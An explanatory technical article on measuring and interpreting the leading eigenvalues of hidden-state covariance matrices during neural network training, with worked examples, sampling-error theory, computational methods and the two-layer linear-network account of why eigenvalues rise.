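# Tracking the leading eigenvalues of hidden states during neural network training

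## What the eigenvalues of hidden states are, and why anyone tracks them

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of intermediate vectors called hidden states. Tracking their leading eigenvalues means repeatedly measuring, during training, how widely these vectors spread across many inputs and in which directions they spread most. Researchers do this because the loss, the usual measure of training progress, is a single number, and a network can change a good deal internally while the loss falls only slowly.

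### Layers, training steps and transformers

A network is a stack of layers. A plain layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output vector is the layer's hidden state for that input, and its entries are called activations. A layer with 768 activations represents each input as a point in a 768-dimensional space. A thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points, and the eigenvalues describe the shape of that cloud.

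At each training step, the training program runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. It then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Pythia, a family of open language models, went through 143,000 of these steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one of them, which anyone can use to measure the hidden states at that step after training has ended.

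Most language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token starts as a vector and passes through a series of blocks. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the passage through block $\ell$ as

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell}).$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, the running vector for each token, and $f^{\ell}$ is whatever the block adds to it. A block has two parts. Attention mixes material from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and then a feed-forward block works on every token separately. The simplest feed-forward block, as Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, describe it, turns a token's vector $x$ into an output $y$ in two steps:

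$$u = Ax + a, \qquad y = B\,\sigma(u) + b.$$

The matrix $A$ expands the vector to a greater width, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, the matrix $B$ returns the vector to its original width, and $a$ and $b$ are adjustable offsets. So "the hidden state" of a transformer can mean the residual stream or the wide vector inside the feed-forward block, either before or after $\sigma$. Jha and Reagen measure the wide vector both before and after $\sigma$. Their numbers aren't directly comparable with those from the residual stream, which is narrower and accumulates the output of every earlier block.

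### Covariance, eigenvalues and a worked example

Take $N$ hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_N$ from one layer, with mean $\bar h$. Their covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^{\top}.$$

Each diagonal entry is the variance of one activation. Each off-diagonal entry is positive if two activations tend to rise together, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose a tiny layer has three activations and this covariance matrix:

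$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & 1.5 & 0\\ 1.5 & 4.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first two activations each have variance 4.5 and tend to rise together, with covariance 1.5, so the points spread furthest along the diagonal between their axes, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The variance in that direction is $(4.5+4.5+2\times1.5)/2 = 6$. It is 3 along the perpendicular diagonal and 1 along the third axis.

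These three directions are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and 6, 3 and 1 are the eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning ($\Sigma v = \lambda v$). The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is the cloud's greatest variance along any direction. The next, $\lambda_2$, is the greatest variance along any direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical tool, consists of finding these principal directions.

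A real layer has hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues. The spectrum is the list of them in descending order, with a head of a few large values and a long tail of small ones. Doubling every activation quadruples every eigenvalue without changing the cloud's shape. Jha and Reagen therefore divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them to get its share, as do Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) in *Spectral Lens*. In the example, the sum is 10, so the eigenvalue shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An eigenvalue trajectory is an eigenvalue or its share plotted against training step.

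Nobody wants to look at a thousand trajectories per layer, so researchers boil the spectrum down. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, use the effective rank, also known as RankMe. With $p_j$ for the shares, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big).$$

In the example, the effective rank is $e^{0.898} \approx 2.45$, or about two and a half directions in use out of three. Three equal eigenvalues would give exactly 3, and a single nonzero one would give 1. Jha and Reagen also use the participation ratio, $1/\sum_j p_j^2$, which here is $1/0.46 \approx 2.17$. It is lower because squaring shrinks small shares. The share of 0.1, for instance, contributes only 0.01 to the 0.46. The participation ratio therefore depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, while the effective rank is more sensitive to the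 small ones.

The spectral exponent $\alpha$ describes how steeply the spectrum falls, using the fit $\lambda_j \propto j^{-\alpha}$. It is the negative of the slope of the best straight line through a plot of the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its rank $j$. A larger $\alpha$ means that fewer directions hold most of the variance. The three points here give $\alpha = 1.56$, though three points are hardly enough to fit a power law.

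Now let $\lambda_1$ double while the other two stay put.

| | Eigenvalues 6, 3, 1 | Eigenvalues 12, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of $\lambda_1$ | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Effective rank | 2.45 | 2.02 |
| Participation ratio | 2.17 | 1.66 |
| Spectral exponent, all three ranks | 1.56 | 2.23 |
| Spectral exponent, ranks 2 and 3 only | 2.71 | 2.71 |

Effective rank and participation ratio always fall when only the largest eigenvalue grows, even though the variance in the other directions is unchanged. A fall in effective rank alone therefore doesn't show whether other directions are losing variance or one direction has gained it. Liu and colleagues fit the exponent in the last row of the table only from rank 100 upward. When only $\lambda_1$ grows, every other share shrinks by the same factor, which lowers their fitted line without changing its slope, so their exponent stays the same. The "spectral exponents"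 reported in two papers can therefore describe different parts of the spectrum.

### Four other sets of eigenvalues

"The eigenvalues of a neural network" is an ambiguous phrase, and four of its other meanings turn up in the same literature.

A closely related quantity is the spectrum of the weights. Weight matrices are often not square, so researchers usually take their singular values, whose squares are the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reviews work that compares these with the singular values of random matrices. In that work, departures from the random pattern mark where a network has learned features, and finding them requires no training data. The weight spectrum depends only on the weights, whereas hidden-state eigenvalues also depend on the inputs. Switching a frozen network's inputs from photographs to line drawings will generally change its hidden-state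 spectrum but not its weight spectrum. *Logic Before Language* (2026) measures the two separately, using effective rank and spectral exponent for the hidden states and stable rank, a measure of concentration, for the weights.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves as the weights move, and the largest is called the sharpness. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ converges along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ only if $\eta\lambda < 2$, so sharpness directly affects whether training is stable. For a model with 125 million weights, the Hessian has 125 million rows, while the covariance matrix of a typical hidden state has 768.

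The Hessian is easy to confuse with the covariance matrix because, as Levin, Leen and Moody point out in *Fast Pruning Using Principal Components*, the correlation matrix of the inputs in linear regression is the Hessian of the squared error, up to a numerical factor. *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices* (1991) is, despite its title, about the Hessian and learning time of a simple network. In a deep network, the two matrices differ by more than a numerical factor.

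A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Its eigenvalues and singular values describe how much the layer grows or shrinks a small change to the hidden state for one particular input. The covariance matrix describes how hidden states spread across many different inputs.

Elman (1990) used recurrent networks to give a network a memory, feeding the pattern of its hidden units back to those same units at the next time step. The same update matrix is applied at every step. A repeated map like this is stable around a fixed point when all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian there have modulus below one, because small disturbances then die away. They die away over positions in the input sequence, whereas an eigenvalue trajectory runs over training steps.

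### What the method promises

A loss curve is hard to interpret. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* gives the example of a bump in a language model's loss, which looks much the same whether it comes from a batch of gibberish or from the model picking up a fundamental capability. Often there is no bump at all. Li and colleagues found that the loss fell almost steadily as several language models trained, while effective rank went down, up and down again.

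The spectrum can be measured at every layer. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), for example, gives the effective rank at every saved checkpoint for each layer of a 28-layer model, which makes 28 curves. Measuring the spectrum also takes fairly little computation, because the network already produces hidden states whenever it processes an input. Shenk, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *Spectral Analysis of Latent Representations*, needed only a few forward passes, or runs of the network from input to output. The measurement also needs no labels, which helps with image classifiers, where somebody has to supply the right answers, but matters little for language models, where the next word of the text is the right answer.

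Researchers track the leading eigenvalues because a few of them are often well above the rest. Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, note that these "spikes" often capture the low-dimensional signal in a learning problem. If the right answer depends on only a few features of the input, we might hope to see a few eigenvalues rise as the network learns those features.

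A larger claim is that eigenvalue trajectories show how information moves through a network. Shenk and colleagues list insight into "the flow of information" as a goal of their method, and Jha and Reagen present theirs as a way to understand how feed-forward blocks regulate information flow. But eigenvalues measure variance, which is not the same as information. Suppose a network's nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, and we multiply all the weights and the offset leading into one unit by ten, then divide the weights leading out of it by ten. The next layer's weighted inputs and the network's outputs stay exactly the same, but the variance of that unit's activation becomes a hundred times larger. Even if that variance was modest before, it may now dominate $\lambda_1$. Only experiments can show whether training produces changes like this, or mostly changes that matter to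 later layers.

The other claim is that the trajectories are related to the model's behaviour. Jha and Reagen hold that spectral signatures can help diagnose model behaviour, and Li and colleagues link phases in the spectrum to phases in a language model's abilities. The weak version of the claim is that the spectrum predicts behaviour, and the strong version is that the leading directions produce it. A correlation between spectra and test scores supports only the weak version.

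Levin and colleagues recognized the problem with the strong form early on, warning that a direction of low variance may still have a large effect on a network's error. They therefore ranked directions by $\lambda_i\lVert w_i\rVert^2$, the variance along a direction times the squared size of the weights that the next layer applies to it. If the directions in the worked example have squared weights of 0.1, 1 and 20, their scores are 0.6, 3 and 20. This reverses the ranking by eigenvalue, so the direction with the smallest eigenvalue matters most.

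### From pruning to live monitoring

Researchers were already running principal component analysis on the hidden units of small trained networks around 1990 to work out what the networks had learned. In 1991, Weigend and Rumelhart called the rank of the covariance matrix of a network's activations the "effective dimension of hidden units" and discussed it in connection with early stopping, which means halting training before a network overfits. Levin and colleagues then used the principal directions of each layer to remove superfluous parts of a finished network. *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, by Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, describes a 1993 experiment by Weigend on the order in which a network learns the eigenvectors of a problem as it trains.

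Shenk and colleagues brought the idea into the training loop in 2019. Their program updates a running covariance matrix for each layer at every training step and reports layer saturation, the fraction of a layer's directions needed to account for 99% of the variance. Later work studied language models. *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, by Liu, Paquette and Sous, follows the spectral exponent across layers and through fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. Li and colleagues analyzed the public checkpoints of models with up to 12 billion weights. Jha and Reagen measure during training. At each logging step, they use every token in the batch to compute two full covariance matrices for each feed-forward block, one before and one after the nonlinear function.

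## How to measure the leading eigenvalues during a training run

An eigenvalue trajectory comes from repeating one measurement on a network that keeps changing. The measurement has seven steps:

1. Set aside a few thousand inputs that the network will never train on.
2. Choose a layer and a point within it, such as the residual stream after block 6.
3. Run the inputs through the network with its weights frozen, and record the hidden state at that point for every token, or only for the last token of each sequence.
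4. Subtract the mean hidden state.
5. Compute the covariance matrix.
6. Extract the $k$ largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors.
7. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them, and keep the raw values too.

The next step is to repeat the whole procedure with the same inputs at the following checkpoint. Checkpoints should be close together at the start of training, because Li and colleagues found that one whole phase of spectral change coincides with the learning-rate warm-up, the short opening period when the step size increases.

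### Choices that change the numbers

**Inputs.** Liu and colleagues reuse a fixed pool of held-out text across checkpoints and runs, so a rise in $\lambda_1$ must come from a change in the network. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* and their later NerVE program, compute each covariance from the current training minibatch. This is more convenient because the network is already processing that batch, but $\lambda_1$ can then also rise because the batch contains, for example, more source code than the last one.

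The full-batch statistics that Jha and Reagen call "exact" are exact for that batch but only an estimate for text in general. A batch can also be a smaller sample than its token count suggests.

**Tokens.** Li and colleagues use the last token of each of 15,000 web-text sequences of up to 512 tokens, because its final hidden state draws on the whole sequence and determines the next prediction. Liu and colleagues use every position, as NerVE does. These choices give different sets of points, whose eigenvalues can differ. Jha and Reagen split the tokens of a small GPT-2 model into early, middle and late positions. The three groups had similar participation ratios before the feed-forward block's nonlinear function, but after it the late tokens' ratio was roughly twice that of the early tokens.

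Pooling positions also adds variance. If every position has equally many tokens, the covariance over all tokens is the average covariance within a position plus the covariance of the position means. A large $\lambda_1$ may therefore mostly reflect a difference in mean between the first few tokens and the rest.

Convolutional image networks raise a similar problem because each layer produces a grid of values for every feature. Shenk and colleagues average over each grid, so a layer with 32 feature maps gives a 32-dimensional vector regardless of image size. This keeps the matrix small but loses all information about how each feature varies across the image.

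Liu and colleagues measure the deepest layer they store. In their 36-layer models, that layer's spectral exponent tracked how much text training would need, while the relation was weak or changed sign in early and middle layers. Li and colleagues found the same broad phases at every depth, so the choice of layer may matter less for describing a trajectory than for predicting something from it.

The exact point where hidden states are recorded also matters, because most transformers normalise the residual stream before each part of a block uses it. LayerNorm, a common method, subtracts the mean of each token's activations and divides by their standard deviation, which gives every token's vector the same length, up to a learned rescaling. Before LayerNorm, a hidden state a hundred times longer than usual contributes ten thousand times as much to the sums of squares, and a few such tokens can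 produce $\lambda_1$ by themselves. After LayerNorm, they contribute about as much as any other token.

**Centring.** Step 4 is still needed if the model uses LayerNorm, because LayerNorm subtracts each token's mean over activations, whereas a covariance requires subtracting each activation's mean over tokens. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the two kinds of centring generally give different dimensionalities.

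Skipping step 4 adds $\bar h\bar h^{\top}$ to the matrix. If we move the centre of the earlier three-dimensional cloud, which has eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1, ten units along the third axis, its shape stays the same, but the uncentred matrix has eigenvalues 101, 6 and 3. The participation ratio drops from 2.17 to 1.18, and $\lambda_1$ now depends almost entirely on how far the mean is from zero.

Papers don't always make clear whether they subtracted the mean. Li and colleagues write that they assume centred features. Jha and Reagen subtract the mean in their main definition, but the memory-saving algorithm they print decomposes $H^{\top}H/N$ and has no subtraction step.

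$\lambda_1$ can be tracked as a raw value or as a share of the sum of all the eigenvalues, and the two can move in opposite directions. If $\lambda_1$ doubles from 6 to 12 while the sum triples from 10 to 30, the raw value rises but the share falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The share leaves out growth in overall scale, while the raw value also changes when the weights are rescaled in ways that don't affect the network's output.

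### A running covariance

Storing every hidden state before computing the covariance matrix takes far more memory than the matrix itself. For 15,000 sequences of 512 tokens and a layer with 4,096 activations, the hidden states take about 126 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, while the matrix takes 67 megabytes.

A running estimate avoids the storage. It needs a count $n$, a mean $\mu$ and a matrix $S$, all starting at zero. For each new hidden state $h$, the program does the following:

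$$n \leftarrow n+1,\qquad \delta = h-\mu,\qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{\delta}{n},\qquad S \leftarrow S + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\delta\delta^{\top}.$$

It can then discard $h$. After the last hidden state, the covariance is $S/(n-1)$. Apart from rounding, this is the same covariance you would get by storing all the hidden states.

Shenk and colleagues use essentially this update, dividing by $n$ at the end, but they apply it at every training step while the weights are changing. Unless the program resets the estimate periodically, hidden states from step 10 and step 10,000 count equally, even though the weights are very different by then, so the estimate lags behind the current network. If the mean hidden state drifts during training, the drift also adds to the measured variance and can inflate $\lambda_1$.

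The remedy is to freeze the weights while the sums accumulate. Jha and Reagen did this for MLP-Mixer, an image network. At six points in training, they ran the whole training set through it, which gave 3.2 million hidden states per layer. The matrices for all twelve layers took up about 432 megabytes. If a separate pass would take too much compute, the program can multiply the old estimate by, say, 0.99 at each step before adding the new batch, so that the contribution of old states fades over about a hundred steps.

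### Power iteration

A full decomposition of a $d \times d$ matrix takes on the order of $d^3$ operations and gives all $d$ eigenvalues. Power iteration finds only the largest. It starts from a random unit vector $v$ and repeats

$$w = \Sigma v,\qquad v \leftarrow \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad \lambda_1 \approx v^{\top}\Sigma v.$$

Each multiplication stretches the part of $v$ along the first eigenvector by $\lambda_1$ and the part along the second by only $\lambda_2$, so the ratio of the second part to the first is multiplied by $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ each time. Convergence is slow if $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are nearly equal. For the three-activation matrix from earlier, starting from $(1,0,0)$, the estimates of $\lambda_1$ are 4.5, 5.4, 5.82 and 5.95, approaching the true value of 6.

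To get the top $k$ eigenvalues, the program keeps $k$ vectors and makes them perpendicular to one another after every round, because otherwise they would all converge to the first eigenvector. The eigenvectors from the previous checkpoint are a good starting point, though it's wise to add a random vector in case a new direction has become important since then.

Power iteration doesn't require computing the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If $X$ contains the $N$ centred hidden states, one per row, then $\Sigma v = X^{\top}(Xv)/(N-1)$, and computing this product takes two passes through $X$.

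| Method | Operations, roughly | Memory, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance, then full decomposition | $Nd^2 + d^3$ | $d^2$ |
| Covariance, then power iteration | $Nd^2 + kd^2$ per round | $d^2 + kd$ |
| Power iteration on stored states | $2Nkd$ per round | $Nd + kd$ |

With 4,096 activations, ten eigenvalues and twenty rounds, the last method takes about a tenth of the arithmetic needed just to form the covariance matrix. However, it requires either storing all the states or running the inputs through the network again in every round.

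Step 7 doesn't require the remaining eigenvalues, because the sum of all the eigenvalues is the trace of $\Sigma$, which is the sum of the activations' variances. The participation ratio can also be computed without an eigendecomposition, as the squared trace divided by the sum of the squared entries of $\Sigma$. Effective rank, however, depends on the whole spectrum.

For a model the size of GPT-2, none of these savings matters much. Jha and Reagen timed their full procedure, with covariance matrices of 3,072 by 3,072, at 14.4 seconds per measurement on a server with a consumer graphics card. Measuring every 1,000 steps lengthened training by 1.3%, and measuring every 200 steps lengthened it by 6.4%. Extracting only the top 256 eigenvalues with the Lanczos method, a refinement of power iteration, still took 12.1 seconds and made their summary numbers less accurate. Even with 512 eigenvalues,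 the participation ratio after the nonlinear function was off by 54%. The trace formula would have avoided this error. Full decomposition is the sensible default at this width, but at four times the width it takes 64 times the arithmetic, so the shortcuts become more attractive.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations that are nothing but independent noise with variance 1. Every true eigenvalue is then 1, but the estimated ones aren't. For $N$ independent samples of a $d$-dimensional vector, with $\gamma = d/N$, the Marchenko-Pastur law puts the estimates between

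$$(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$$

when both $d$ and $N$ are large. With 2,000 samples, $\gamma = 0.5$ and the range runs from 0.09 to 2.91. The top eigenvalue comes out at nearly three times its true value because, with so many directions available, there is always one along which this particular sample happens to vary a lot.

Now give one direction a true variance $\ell$ greater than 1, and leave the rest as noise. Whether it shows up depends on a threshold named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who proved it for complex-valued data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Below $\ell = 1+\sqrt{\gamma}$, the top estimated eigenvalue sits at the edge of the noise, just as if the direction weren't there. Above the threshold it separates from the noise, but the estimate is too high. Johnstone and Paul (2018),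 in *PCA in High Dimensions*, give its limiting value, along with the squared overlap between the estimated eigenvector $v$ and the true one $u$:

$$\lambda_1 \approx \ell + \frac{\gamma\,\ell}{\ell-1}, \qquad (v\cdot u)^2 \approx \frac{1-\gamma/(\ell-1)^2}{1+\gamma/(\ell-1)}.$$

An overlap of 1 means that the two directions coincide, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. For 1,000 activations, the formulas give:

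| | 2,000 samples | 20,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Upper edge of the noise | 2.91 | 1.50 |
| Detection threshold for $\ell$ | 1.71 | 1.22 |
| A true eigenvalue of 3 appears near | 3.75 | 3.08 |
| Its squared eigenvector overlap | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| A true eigenvalue of 1.5 appears near | 2.91 | 1.65 |
| Its squared eigenvector overlap | 0 | 0.73 |

With 2,000 samples, you can't tell a true eigenvalue of 1.5 from noise by looking at the top eigenvalue or its eigenvector. Johnstone and Paul note that a test using all the eigenvalues does better than chance below the threshold, and that its power rises towards 1 as the true value approaches the threshold. Such a test can show that some direction stands out, but it can't identify that direction.

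This can distort trajectories. Suppose the true variance along one direction grows steadily from 1 to 3 during training. With 2,000 samples per checkpoint, the recorded $\lambda_1$ stays at about 2.91 until the true value passes 1.71. It is only 3.0 when the true value is 2, then climbs to 3.75 as the true value reaches 3. The plot would show a plateau followed by a rise, and a reader might conclude that the network suddenly learned something. Measuring again with ten times as many inputs would show whether the plateau is real.

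It's possible to correct an eigenvalue above the noise edge. Solving the first formula for $\ell$ gives

$$\ell = \frac{\lambda+1-\gamma+\sqrt{(\lambda+1-\gamma)^2-4\lambda}}{2},$$

which turns 3.75 back into 3. It does nothing for the eigenvector, whose squared overlap is still 0.7.

The hidden states of a trained layer don't have the flat floor of unit noise assumed above, so 2.91 has no direct counterpart in their spectrum. A practical substitute is to split the held-out sequences in half, compute the leading eigenvectors from each half, and trust only those that match across the two halves.

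The formulas also assume independent samples, but neighbouring tokens share a topic, an author and most of their context. *Eigenvalue density of empirical covariance matrix for correlated samples* extends the theory to dependent samples when the dependence is known. *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples* (2021) discusses a rougher remedy, which is to divide the number of samples by the typical length of the correlation. If hidden states stay correlated over about ten tokens, 20,000 consecutive tokens count as roughly 2,000 independent ones, and the left-hand column of the table applies instead of the right. For the same reason, the split into halves should be by sequence, not by token. Taking one token per sequence, as Li and colleagues do, largely avoids the problem but yields far fewer samples from the same text.

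Summary numbers have a sampling bias of their own. Chun and colleagues show that the participation ratio comes out too low in small samples. When every activation in the layer is on record, their result reduces to approximately

$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{\text{true value}}.$$

When the true participation ratio is 100, the ordinary estimate is about 50 with 100 samples and 91 with 1,000. The bias also makes changes during training look smaller. With 100 samples, a real rise from 50 to 200 appears as a rise from 33 to 67. Chun and colleagues remove most of the bias by excluding from their averages every term that uses the same sample twice. They tested the correction on Llama 3, a language model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, using the last tokens of up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate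 was much too low at every layer, though it still showed the overall rise and fall across layers. The corrected estimate stayed steady as the number of sentences changed.

Sampling more tokens doesn't always give a value closer to the full batch's. In Jha and Reagen's comparison, the participation ratio after the nonlinear function differed from the full-batch value by 10% with a tenth of the tokens and by 30% with half of them. Sampling error alone should shrink as the sample grows, so something else probably contributed, perhaps variation between training runs.

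### When two directions change places

Software sorts eigenvalues by size, so "$\lambda_1$" means whichever direction has the most variance at that checkpoint. It need not be the same direction as before. Suppose the variance along direction A falls during training while the variance along a perpendicular direction B rises:

| Training step | Variance along A | Variance along B | Recorded $\lambda_1$ | Recorded $\lambda_2$ |
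|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The recorded $\lambda_1$ dips slightly and recovers. The spectra at steps 1,000 and 4,000 are identical, but a different direction is dominant at step 4,000. Effective rank, participation ratio and spectral exponent do not detect this change because they depend only on the eigenvalues.

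Li and colleagues prove a result for singular values that explains why. For a covariance matrix with distinct eigenvalues, the equivalent result is that $\lambda_i$ changes at the rate $v_i^{\top}\dot\Sigma v_i$, where $\dot\Sigma$ is the rate of change of the covariance. This is the rate of change of the variance along the current eigenvector $v_i$, so the eigenvector's rotation does not affect $\lambda_i$ to first order.

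The way to catch an exchange is to save the eigenvectors and compute their squared overlaps between checkpoints $s$ and $t$:

$$O_{ij} = \big(v_i^{(s)}\cdot v_j^{(t)}\big)^2.$$

Squaring is necessary because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. If nothing has moved, $O$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Between steps 2,000 and 3,000 in the example, it is

$$O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

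so the old first direction is now second and the old second is now first. In a real network A and B usually have some covariance, and their eigenvalues approach each other and turn away without quite meeting. The eigenvectors then swing round over several checkpoints, and the overlaps pass through intermediate values.

Intermediate values can also come from noise. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the sample can rotate their eigenvectors substantially within the plane they span. We can instead compare the whole plane by adding all the entries of $O$ for the two directions and dividing by two. In the example, this gives 1 because the two leading directions span the same plane throughout.

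Sampling error keeps the measured overlap below 1 even when the direction hasn't moved. If the directions estimated from two independent samples each have a squared overlap of 0.7 with the true direction, as in the 2,000-sample example, their squared overlap with each other is only about $0.7^2 = 0.49$. Researchers therefore need a baseline, the overlap between estimates from two halves of the inputs at a single checkpoint, before they can interpret a low value as a rotation.

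NerVE saves memory by computing eigenvalues without eigenvectors, so you can't tell from its records whether two eigenvectors have exchanged ranks. Storing the top ten eigenvectors of a 4,096-wide layer would take only 164 kilobytes per checkpoint.

Overlaps are meaningful only within a single training run. The activations may be in a different order in two runs with different random starting weights, so activation 17 in one run has no particular connection with activation 17 in the other.

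### What a study should report

At a minimum, a reader needs to know:

- where the inputs came from, how many sequences and tokens there were, and whether they stayed the same at every checkpoint;
- which layer and which point within it the study measured, on which side of any normalisation, and for which tokens;
- whether the study subtracted the mean, and how it computed the covariance and the eigenvalues;
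- the raw leading eigenvalues together with the total variance, from which anyone can work out the shares;
- how much the results differ between two halves of the inputs, split by sequence;
- the eigenvector overlaps between checkpoints, wherever the study treats $\lambda_1$ as one continuing direction;
- whether it compares runs at the same number of training tokens or at the same loss;
- the results of several training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices.

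Studies of large models often leave out the last item because of its cost. Li and colleagues worked from published checkpoints and couldn't retrain the models, so they computed error bars for pretraining by repeating the measurement on different subsets of text. Those error bars show how much the results depend on the choice of text, but not whether a second training run would have followed the same trajectory. Liu and colleagues trained one of their models from several seeds at the same batch size. The resulting spectra were much closer to one another than to those from other batch sizes, which is good evidence that the differences they report between batch sizes aren't due to the seed.

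## Why leading eigenvalues grow during training

A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so the variance of its outputs along a direction can grow because the weights change or because the inputs vary more. In a small network without nonlinear functions, we can calculate the effect of the weight changes exactly. The equations show why learning makes the leading eigenvalues rise, and why they often rise one after another.

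### The two-layer linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with one hidden layer:

$$h = W_1x, \qquad \hat y = W_2h.$$

A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but two matrices learn differently because the gradient for each depends on the other.

The first assumption is that the inputs are whitened: they have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. What the network can learn then depends only on the correlations between the inputs $x$ and the correct outputs $y$, which a singular value decomposition splits into modes:

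$$\mathbb{E}[yx^{\top}] = \sum_k s_k\,u_kv_k^{\top}.$$

Mode $k$ links an input pattern $v_k$ to an output pattern $u_k$ with strength $s_k$. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The mode that separates animals from plants is stronger than the modes that separate birds from fish or flowers from trees, because it explains more of the data.

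Suppose that $W_1$ maps each $v_k$ to its own direction $r_k$ in the hidden layer with gain $b$, and $W_2$ maps $r_k$ to $u_k$ with gain $c$. If the directions $r_k$ are perpendicular, the modes don't affect one another. With very small steps, gradient descent on the squared error then gives, for each mode,

$$\tau\frac{db}{dt} = c\,(s-bc), \qquad \tau\frac{dc}{dt} = b\,(s-bc),$$

where $\tau$ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Each gain grows in proportion to the other, so if both are tiny, both grow slowly at first. The difference $b^2-c^2$ never changes.

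The last assumption is that the initial weights are small and balanced, with $b=c$. The network's overall gain on the mode, $a=bc=b^2$, then obeys

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{a(0)}-1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve that starts at $a(0)$ and levels off at $s$.

The hidden state is $h=\sum_k\sqrt{a_k}\,(v_k\cdot x)\,r_k$. The variables $v_k\cdot x$ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the covariance matrix of $h$ is $\sum_k a_k r_kr_k^{\top}$. Its eigenvectors are the directions $r_k$, and its eigenvalues are the gains $a_k$.

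Take two modes with $s=3$ and $s=1$, both starting at $a(0)=0.001$, with $\tau=1$. A mode reaches half its final height at

$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a(0)}-1\right),$$

which is 1.33 for the stronger mode and 3.45 for the weaker one. The loss in this table is half the sum of the squared remaining errors, $(s-a)^2$.

| Time | Eigenvalue of the mode with $s=3$ | Eigenvalue of the mode with $s=1$ | Loss | Participation ratio |
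|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 | 1.58 |

While $a$ is small, it grows exponentially at rate $2s/\tau$. In one unit of time, the stronger mode grows about 400-fold and the weaker one about sevenfold, so a threefold difference in strength is enough to separate them clearly. A network with a single weight matrix and no hidden layer wouldn't show these stages. Its gains would follow $s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$ if they started at zero, and every mode would reach half its final value at the same time.

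The participation ratio in the last column falls from 2 to almost 1 and then climbs back towards 1.6, although both eigenvalues rise throughout.

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 output features generated by a branching tree. Linear networks with small random initial weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well, even though their modes interact at first. A network with a smooth nonlinear function, tanh, did too, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task. The simulations tracked the strength of each input-output mode, not the eigenvalues of the hidden states.

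### When a rise means that the network has learned a feature

In this model, a rising eigenvalue means the network has learned a feature, because $a_k$ is both the variance along $r_k$ and the network's gain on mode $k$. A direction that predicts nothing has $s=0$, so its eigenvalue never rises.

The two quantities coincide only under the assumptions above. Whitened inputs ensure that differences in variance come from the weights. Balanced gains make the variance $b^2$ equal to the overall gain $bc$. Small initial weights keep the eigenvalues small before learning begins.

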